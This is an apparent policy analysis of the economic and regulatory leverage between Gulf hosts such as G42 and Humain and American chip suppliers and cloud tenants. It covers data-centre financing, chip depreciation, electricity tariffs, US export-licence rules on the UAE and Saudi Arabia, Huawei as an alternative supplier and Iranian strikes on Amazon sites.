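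The same post describes two loans that Humain signed with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund on 8 November 2026. One provides up to $293 million for chips in data centres with 25 megawatts of computing load. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. If Humain defaulted because it could not get more chips, one part of the Saudi state would owe the money to another.

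In September 2026 Humain also planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from foreign and local investors for data centres in Saudi Arabia, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Foreign investors who joined would be in a weaker position than Nvidia because they would have money sunk there and no control over the next delivery of chips. Vernon's theory would therefore fit them better than it fits the suppliers.

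### Humain's joint projects

In November 2025 Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to develop a network of data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of more than 500 megawatts. xAI would use it to train and run its Grok models. Humain's release, *HUMAIN Expands Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA*, says the first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300 chips, apparently the same ones Humain had said in May it would buy. So the first chips probably belong to the Saudi host, although the project is joint.

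Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) cites a report that Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX. Humain therefore has a small stake in its tenant, as Microsoft does in its landlord. *Nvidia in the Gulf* also describes xAI as a co-founder of Humain, but Soliman's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) calls Humain a state-owned company established by the crown prince. Soliman's description fits the other accounts better.

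Humain's plan with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the first phase was due to start before the end of the year and the large deployments in mid-2027. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no contract value, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia is investing or only selling chips. The 2027 phase is to use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which Humain has not yet received.

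Other Saudi projects look more like ordinary tenancies. The AI cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts at a campus planned by Humain and the developer DataVolt at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The Saudi Gazette reports that Amazon is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. This does not necessarily mean that Amazon will own the chips.

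| Arrangement | Who paid for the buildings | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Main users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Bahrain and the UAE | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Its cloud customers | Running, with disruption |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Probably G42 for some sites | Microsoft | Microsoft | Its cloud customers | Running |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |
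| Core42 | G42 | G42 | Core42 | Its cloud customers | Running |
| Humain and xAI | Humain and xAI, shares unknown | Probably Humain at first | Unclear | xAI | More than 500 MW planned |
| Humain and Nvidia | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | An American customer for 50 of 84 MW | First phase due to start by the end of the year |

### How long each side's money is exposed

Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt at $37.9 billion but does not divide it between chips and buildings. At the density that SemiAnalysis gives for GB300s, a gigawatt holds about 480,000 chips. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and the network, the computing equipment costs about $24 billion, which leaves about $14 billion for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. New power plants would probably cost extra.

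The split between chips and long-lived assets is uncertain because the total cost is uncertain. The Straits Times puts the same gigawatt at $30 billion, which would leave only $6 billion for the long-lived assets. Humain's chip loan is about $12 million per megawatt, half the $24 million assumed here for chips, so it probably covers only part of the purchase.

The next table shows how much of the $38 billion would remain over time. It uses the two rates at which H100 rents fell, without and with the 2026 shortage, and assumes that the buildings lose 3% of their value a year.

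| Value left in 1 gigawatt, $ billion | New | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Chips, losing 8% a year | 24 | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Chips, losing 21% a year | 24 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

At the faster rate, the buildings are worth more than the chips in less than three years. That reverses the positions Vernon described wherever an American company puts its own chips in a hall the host built. After five years the company has $7 billion left in the country and can leave by not replacing its chips, while the host still has $12 billion in the site and would then need another tenant. The company's exposure is highest just after each delivery of chips and falls until the next one.

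Where the host has also bought the chips, as G42 probably has at Stargate UAE, it bears the depreciation in both rows of the table. The halls may also lose value faster than 3% a year if future chips need different cooling or much more power per rack.

### Pressure short of a break

Each side can worsen the other's position without ending the deal. A host can start by raising the price of electricity. *The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis of Saudi Arabia's data centre plans, gives a Saudi tariff for cloud computing of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for US industry. A gigawatt of chips running all year would use at least 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $420 million at the Saudi price.

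Doubling the tariff would therefore bring in another $420 million a year. If the tenant spread the cost of the chips over five years and the buildings over twenty, the site would cost about $5.9 billion a year including power. Doubling the tariff would add only 7% to that, so the tenant would be unlikely to leave. A threat to cut off chips does little to prevent this kind of creeping expropriation. But raising the tariff works only if someone else pays for the power. If G42 pays for it at Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi would mostly be charging its own company.

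The host runs its own queue for permits and grid connections. The Saudi loans would pay for 1 gigawatt of grid connections but only 25 megawatts of chips, and Nexithon Technologies expects whoever controls the connections to be able to set terms for everyone else. Spare connections are a cheap way to get that influence, since $373 million is about 1% of the cost of a gigawatt of data centres, but they earn nothing until someone connects chips to them.

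A host also controls who enters the building, and it can delay engineers' visas or hold spare parts at customs. Data law, much of it unsettled, is another source of pressure. Marks asks whose law would govern a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if an American company trained the model in Saudi Arabia, and whether Riyadh could block a demand from Washington to disclose them. Saudi rules on keeping data in the country cover personal data, not AI models. A government could exploit that uncertainty after a tenant had moved in, which may be why Marks finds few training partnerships and many more contracts for running finished models.

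Suppliers exert pressure mostly through software. Soliman recommends that the United States supply the Gulf's processors and secure the firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and the cloud systems that run on top of it. Nvidia could slow its software updates. Installed chips would keep working, but security flaws would go unpatched and some new AI models would need software the host did not have.

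OpenAI and Oracle could do more at Stargate UAE because they operate it. If they withdrew their engineers and management systems, G42 would have the chips but no working service. Core42's experience suggests that G42 could restart the chips itself. But it would have lost the site's main user, and it could not easily find another without breaking its promises to Washington, because the campus is reserved for approved companies. Core42's own chips are much less exposed to such a withdrawal.

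Access to AI models is the quickest to withdraw. The deal was to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the site would connect every government agency to the most advanced models. OpenAI could suspend that service from abroad within hours and restore it as easily, so a threat to suspend it is more credible than a threat to halt chip deliveries permanently. OpenAI has no such control over an open model, which anyone can download and run. Phenomenal World reports that OpenAI already offers its most advanced open models from data centres in Saudi Arabia.

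Marks thinks the tenants are the ones locked in. An oil customer can switch suppliers, he argues, but a computing tenant's data, model weights and customers are tied to the landlord's building. That may be true of a company halfway through a long training run, but Marks himself calls the running of finished models migratory and sensitive to price. A company can also copy model weights to another data centre far more easily than it can move a mine, though it needs free chips there, and those were scarce in early 2026.

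### What cheap power costs the host

The electricity discount is also a concession by the host. Marks cites an estimate by the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center, a Saudi energy institute, that AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of the kingdom's electricity by 2030 if they grow quickly. He argues that the state can absorb the gap between the tariff and the real cost of generating power when data centres account for 1% of demand, but at 11% it may have to pass the cost to utilities, other industries or households.

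If power from new plants costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centres pay 4.8 cents, the state loses about $280 million a year on each gigawatt, or $1.7 billion a year at the 6 gigawatts that Humain wants to reach by 2034. The state might therefore raise the tariff later to stop losing money, and an American tenant could easily mistake the increase for hold-up.

The discount on electricity saves less than it seems to. The same institute estimates that Saudi prices cut the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%. But for a gigawatt of expensive AI chips, paying 4.8 rather than 9 cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $370 million a year, or 6% of the yearly cost. The 30% estimate may assume cheaper equipment or include savings on other things. If 6% is closer, cheap power alone gives an American company little reason to stay after a quarrel, and how quickly a site can be built and how much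 power is available matter more.

The UAE faces a larger commitment relative to its size. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the first gigawatt lost its tenants, the grid could probably absorb the spare electricity, about 5% of demand. It could not quickly absorb a quarter, so the UAE's alternatives to keeping its tenants get worse as the campus grows.

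### Data embassies and investment treaties

A host that wants tenants can promise in advance not to use some of its powers. One way to do this is to create a data embassy, which is a data centre, or part of one, where the host agrees that its own data laws will not apply. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of its government records safe abroad. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE might set up such zones for American data centres. Bahrain passed a decree in 2018 that lets foreign cloud customers keep their data under their own country's law, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law on data embassies in 2025.

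These promises resemble the stability clauses that mining companies ask for. In both cases, a government that grants an exemption by decree can withdraw it the same way. An agreement with Washington would be harder to break, because the host would risk its chip licences as well as one company's goodwill. Even then, a data embassy covers only the law on data, so the host could still raise the electricity tariff or delay the permit for the next data hall.

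An investment treaty covers more, including expropriation and unfair treatment in general. Of the three hosts, only Bahrain has a bilateral investment treaty with the United States, in force since 2001. An American company might get similar protection in the UAE or Saudi Arabia by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host.

The treaty therefore protects Amazon in Bahrain, where the least computing is planned. A treaty would have less to protect at Stargate UAE, because G42 paid for the buildings and probably owns the chips, though OpenAI could try to bring a claim if its lease were broken. A treaty would matter more to the Emirati funds that have invested in data centres in the United States, but they don't have one either.

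## Export rules on the next delivery

No contract between a Gulf company and an American one can guarantee the next shipment of chips, because the US government has to allow the export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which shipments need a licence and who gets one. Its rules give Washington a lot of control over chips that have not yet left the factory and much less over chips already running in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

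### Licences since 2023

Export rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group D:4, which exists because of concerns about missile technology, included all three Gulf hosts when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls beyond China. The licence requirement depended on the destination, so even an American cloud company needed a licence to equip its own data centre in the Gulf.

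The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for the best chips to every country, with easier terms for some. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. According to the law firm Covington, the bureau went back to enforcing the requirement in place before January 2025, which still covered the three Gulf hosts.

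When an export needs a licence, BIS can refuse the application, leave it waiting or approve it with conditions. Export licences are confidential, but a January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales to China gives an idea of what the conditions can look like. It requires the buyer to screen its customers, an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

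### The July 2026 rule on the UAE

BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5, with close American allies, on 10 July 2026, citing the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, also removes the country from group D:4 and from D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons.

Countries in A:5 do not normally need licences for advanced chips, but BIS made an exception for the UAE. A shipment there still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are approved entities, meaning organisations that the rules name as allowed to receive advanced chips in the UAE without one. The list has three parts:

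- Government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- G42 and Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The American companies can also receive other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre, without individual licences. G42 and Core42 can receive only the chips and related computing equipment this way.

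The American companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, which owns many of G42's halls, is not on the list, so an exporter would need to be sure that Khazna was only the landlord. The condition applies to whoever receives and uses the chips, not to whoever pays for them, so MGX could apparently finance chips for G42 without being on the list.

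BIS writes that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for shipments to MGX. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this sentence appears only in the rule's introduction and authorises nothing. Each shipment still needs a licence, and BIS could review applications less favourably without amending the regulations.

The rule sets no limit on quantity. The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 chips, but state-backed companies such as G42 can now buy millions (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). In terms of the two predictions, Washington has approved a very large volume in advance, which favours the host, and has done so for nine months.

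### The deadline in April 2027

G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, the two companies must become US companies by then or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS does not define a US company. BIS therefore decides what G42 must do to qualify and whether it has done so. The term could mean a company registered in the United States, run from there, or mostly owned by Americans. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be mostly American-owned.

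An expiry date on G42's approval works like a forced renegotiation. To take away a permanent approval, Washington would have to publish a new rule and offend a close partner. An approval with an expiry date lapses without any action by Washington, so G42 has to ask for a renewal at a time Washington has chosen, and Washington can then set conditions. In Vernon's account, the host reopens the terms after the money is sunk. Here the supplier's government has arranged to reopen them, after G42 has built the first halls but before most of Stargate UAE's chips have arrived.

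If G42 has to reapply, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. A missed deadline does not count as approval. BIS assesses each case on US security and foreign policy interests, taking into account the applicant's compliance record. These criteria are broad enough to allow almost any US demand.

G42 could try to buy as many chips as possible before April, but chips waiting for a hall to open lose value without earning anything. If prices fell by 21% a year, the rate at which H100 rents fell before the 2026 shortage, a $50,000 chip that spent a year in a warehouse would lose about $10,000 in value. Stockpiling would help G42 through a short dispute but would be an expensive way to prepare for a long one.

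Chips could still enter the UAE after a missed deadline. G42 could apply for individual licences, as it did before July. The American companies' approval has no expiry date, so Oracle or OpenAI could keep bringing chips into Abu Dhabi for their own use, as long as G42 was neither the recipient nor an end user. The site would keep growing, but American companies would own the new chips. The UAE government's approval doesn't expire either, so a ministry could import chips and run them itself, though it could not pass them to G42 as a contractor.

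The deadline therefore threatens G42's ownership of chips much more than Abu Dhabi's role in hosting them. That makes the threat more credible, since Washington could carry it out without hurting its own cloud companies. The threat would also hurt G42 before anyone carried it out, because a tenant choosing a data centre for 2028 has to consider that G42 might not have the chips, and may decide to bring its own.

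Washington may still extend the approval without getting much in return, as it did when it licensed fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 1980. A deadline gives Washington leverage only if G42 believes it would let the approval expire.

### How quickly the rules can change

For most US regulations, the agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from these steps, and BIS used the exemption for its UAE rule. The rule took effect the day BIS released it, four days before its official publication.

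BIS could reverse the rule in the same way. It would not have to warn G42, which would have no formal opportunity to object first. A consultation requirement would have delayed the UAE's new status, but it would also have protected that status once granted.

BIS has already changed its export rules at short notice. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended an export rule for a year from 10 November 2025, 41 days after BIS had published it. In November 2026, BIS issued a major rule on remote access to chips that took effect on the day of publication, with comments due two months later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. But the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes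 the rule as long awaited, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. A Gulf government with good contacts at the Commerce Department could therefore find that another part of the US government had written the next rule.

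Reversing the UAE's status would be harder politically than legally. American companies with data centres there would object, and moving the whole country back to D:4 would disrupt trade in other goods. But BIS could remove a single name from the list without affecting Microsoft's and Amazon's shipments. With the list, Washington can shorten an approval or drop Core42 but not G42, which are smaller steps than it took when it cut off Sri Lanka's aid.

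Washington can also restrict access to AI models, separately from chips. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

### Saudi Arabia and Bahrain still need licences

Saudi Arabia received none of this and remains in group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for each purchase of advanced chips. Washington licensed up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025, on the same day Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock. The licence covers about 6% of that number.

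Humain's known plans exceed its licence. Its first cluster for xAI and its October 2026 project with Nvidia together need about 45,000 chips, including some Vera Rubin chips, which a licence for GB300s would not ordinarily cover. Unless the two plans overlap or Humain has received unannounced licences, it will need further US approval before the large deployments of mid-2027.

The November 2026 rule gave the Saudi licence requirement a firmer legal basis. BIS had been relying on enforcement guidance and leftover parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the older requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies'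 own shipments to those five countries if the exporter reports them. Amazon can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not to Riyadh or Bahrain.

The same change could have removed the legal basis for requiring licences from Emirati companies outside the approved list. In July, BIS had kept that requirement by relying on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide one. The summary of the November rule lists no change for the UAE, so the approved list presumably still applies.

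| Recipient | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? (early December 2026) | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | None |
| The eight listed American companies, in the UAE | No | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Yes, with a promise of favourable review | Does not apply |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Does not apply |
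| Humain and other buyers in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Does not apply |
| Amazon and other buyers in Bahrain | Yes | Does not apply |

Washington has more control over each delivery to Humain in Saudi Arabia than over those to G42, because it can slow a Humain shipment without announcing anything. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. If so, Saudi Arabia would probably get its own list, perhaps also with an expiry date for Humain.

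### The conditions that lapsed

When BIS stopped requiring licences for G42 and Core42, it also gave up the licence conditions on new shipments. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department had approved the earlier sales subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The licences had also limited remote access from China to data centres in the UAE. Without these conditions, Washington has less information about how G42 uses its chips and less authority to object.

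The limits on remote access were important because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country. There were exceptions, such as knowingly helping to train a model for military intelligence, but for ordinary commercial customers the main obstacle was a licence condition.

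Core42 expects the July rule to strengthen AI security rather than weaken it, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to satisfy the earlier licences. They can keep using these systems, and have good reason to while G42's renewal is pending. But relaxing a voluntary safeguard would not break an export rule, whereas relaxing one required by a licence would.

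The November rule restored part of what had lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide. It seems to apply to G42 and Core42, because BIS placed the new control in part 744 of the regulations, and the July rule keeps approved entities subject to part 744.

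The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. A G42 data centre could serve small Chinese customers without a licence, but would need one to serve a Chinese customer that wanted to train a large model.

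### Chips already delivered

The rule also covers chips that arrived before it existed. If a data centre starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies after the original export, the owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get one. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

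A data centre that ignores the rule will "face future export restrictions". BIS also says it could respond to a country that tolerates evasion by restricting imports from it, requiring new licences for chips, downgrading its export status or blacklisting the companies involved. These penalties all affect later trade. They don't let Washington recover chips already delivered, and no export rule lets it switch them off from abroad.

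Blacklisting works the same way. It makes it very hard for a company to get controlled American goods, but it does not stop the machines the company already has. In late November 2026, the United States was about to add Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip firm, to its trade blacklist, according to Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026).

The rules let a host keep running its chips but restrict what else it can do with them. G42 would need a licence to transfer an advanced chip to an Emirati company outside the approved list, and may need one to send it to another country. A host that had lost its supplier could keep earning rent from its chips, but would find it hard to sell them legally. If G42's approval lapsed in April, it could keep using the chips it had, but replacements for broken ones would again need a licence.

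Enforcement inside the Gulf depends largely on cooperation. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. If an Emirati company misled BIS and its government protected it, Washington's main response would be to stop later deliveries, which would mainly deter a host that wanted more chips.

### Bills before Congress

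Three bills would take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The MATCH Act, which is mainly about chipmaking equipment, would press allied countries to match American controls on it.

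None of the three was law in mid-November 2026. Their supporters wanted to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. Hancock reports that after Huang's fall, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass the chip bills, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for leaving them out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

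A law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which could help or hurt the Gulf. The administration could not waive a legal requirement for the UAE unless Congress had allowed waivers, so it would have less to offer in negotiations. The Chip Security Act would probably affect the Gulf most directly. It would give Washington a better chance of finding out if someone moved an accelerator from Abu Dhabi to China, but a chip's location would not show who was using it remotely.

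## Supply and cost data: where each side could go instead

A halt in deliveries would hurt a Gulf host less if it could get chips elsewhere, just as a quarrel with its host would hurt an American company less if it could build elsewhere. A party's outside option is what it would get from its best alternative, and a party with a good one can bargain harder. Both sides' outside options changed in 2026, when Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf and American voters turned against new ones at home.

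### Chips from Huawei

The most plausible supplier outside US control is Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which will equal about 23 million H100s.

The Gulf alone could use nearly all of Huawei's output. According to Just Security, G42 wanted 100,000 Nvidia chips a year and Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years. If these were all GB300s, the two companies would need the equivalent of about 790,000 H100s a year, or 90% of what Huawei will make in 2026. Replacing the chips covered by a single US licence would be easier, since the 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed for G42 in 2025 equal about 90,000 H100s, or a tenth of Huawei's output.

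Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows roughly what a site full of Ascend chips can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100s and its power capacity at 170 megawatts. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The first phase of Stargate UAE should have three times Horinger's computing power and need only slightly more electricity. Epoch AI's cost estimates work out at about $38 million per megawatt for both, so they don't show which kind of site is cheaper.

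Horinger uses older Ascend chips, but the newest one, the Ascend 950, still has only about half the speed of an H100. It is a closer competitor for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory speed from either company, but 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia. Huawei will make only about 320,000 of this better version in 2026, and Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip.

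About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips need foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If it had only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese customers would compete with the Gulf for Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would meet only about half of China's demand for high-end AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If Chinese companies have to smuggle in Nvidia's chips on this scale, Huawei probably has few of its own to spare. Beijing might still send some to the Gulf for political reasons.

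*If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the war, called China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, partly because China did not tightly regulate chip exports. That may be changing, since China proposed export controls in October 2026 on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

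A host that turned to Huawei would also put its American supply at risk. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times. Huawei is therefore mainly a fallback for the UAE after a break with Washington, and a poor one. If Huawei could replace only a tenth of the income from fast-ageing chips, the threshold for breaking the deal would rise from 22% to 30%. A supplier that could replace half would raise it to 61%.

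### AMD, Qualcomm, Cerebras and Groq

The Gulf companies have American suppliers besides Nvidia. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* lists AMD and Qualcomm among the companies that agreed to supply Humain and G42 in 2025. Cerebras and Groq, two smaller American chip designers, compete mainly on how fast their chips run trained models.

Buying from several chipmakers protects a host against commercial risks. If Nvidia raised its prices or served other customers first, Humain could order more from AMD, which limits how much Nvidia can demand.

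Switching suppliers doesn't help if Washington stops the deliveries. The export rules apply to chips above certain levels of performance, whatever the brand, so an AMD accelerator as powerful as Nvidia's best needs the same licence. The rules also cover European and Asian chips that rely on American technology. Slower chips may be exempt, but they would not keep a data centre near the frontier.

More suppliers could help indirectly, since a cut-off would cost several American companies their sales and give each a reason to lobby against it.

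### Investing abroad

A Gulf state can also invest in data centres abroad. Just Security reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX recently increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris whose main user is the French AI company Mistral. In July MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever for AI deals (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). At $38 million per megawatt, the fund would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts of data centres.

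These investments could earn as much as a site in Abu Dhabi, and Iran is less likely to bomb them. Several of the companies that might build in the Gulf also want Gulf investment. Gulf state funds already own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

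A data centre near Paris is subject to French law, so Abu Dhabi could not raise its electricity tariff or reserve its computing for Emirati ministries. It probably also relies on American chips, though France can get them more easily. Investing abroad is a good alternative for a host that wants a return on its capital, but much less useful if it wants computing under its own control.

### The Gulf's share of American plans

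OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 as an illustrative figure. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt, due in January 2028, would be about 8% of that. The first 200 megawatts would be about 4% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026, if it grows at the steady rate the 12-gigawatt figure implies.

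OpenAI has larger sites under construction in the United States. Epoch AI projects 2 gigawatts in Shackelford County, Texas, and its *OpenAI Stargate* projects 1.4 gigawatts in Saline Township, Michigan. Neither will reach full size until the end of 2028, almost a year after the Abu Dhabi site. OpenAI has also shown that it can move planned capacity, by dropping an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and assigning the capacity to other locations. Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

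The next table compares the main sites on one scale. The licence figure assumes that a GB300 equals about 2.6 H100s, and the Colossus 2 figure comes from that site's comparison with Horinger.

| Site or supply | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| 35,000 GB300s, the size of one 2025 licence | About 90,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 |
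| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2.0 million |
| Saline Township, full size | 2.9 million |
| Shackelford County, full size | 4.2 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

Other American companies have less at stake. Fattah and colleagues report that Amazon will provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia's AI Zone by 2028. xAI, however, may come to depend on the Gulf more than OpenAI does, since its planned Saudi site of more than 500 megawatts could have over half the computing power that Colossus 2 has now. But the site's first 18,000 chips would provide only about 4% of Colossus 2's computing power.

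On these figures, American companies could fairly easily replace the capacity they have in the Gulf today. Replacing the full 5 gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi and the more than 6 gigawatts planned by Humain would be much harder, but neither plan is close to completion. The Gulf's leverage over American companies therefore depends on data centers that its state-backed companies have yet to finish.

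### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

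Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. The Straits Times confirmed with two sources that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Responsible Statecraft dates the threat to a few days before a ceasefire. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Satellite images showed damage to two of them. By early September, Iran and the United States were exchanging strikes once more.

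Amazon gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. In the UAE, it could not restore data stored only in one of the region's three zones. In Bahrain, damage across several zones had effectively taken the whole region offline. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update in the coming months.

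Amazon said most customers had already restarted their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach. These were mostly ordinary cloud customers, whose work is easier to move than a long training run on thousands of chips. Still, their departure supports the view that a Gulf host cannot keep computing customers simply because their data is in its territory.

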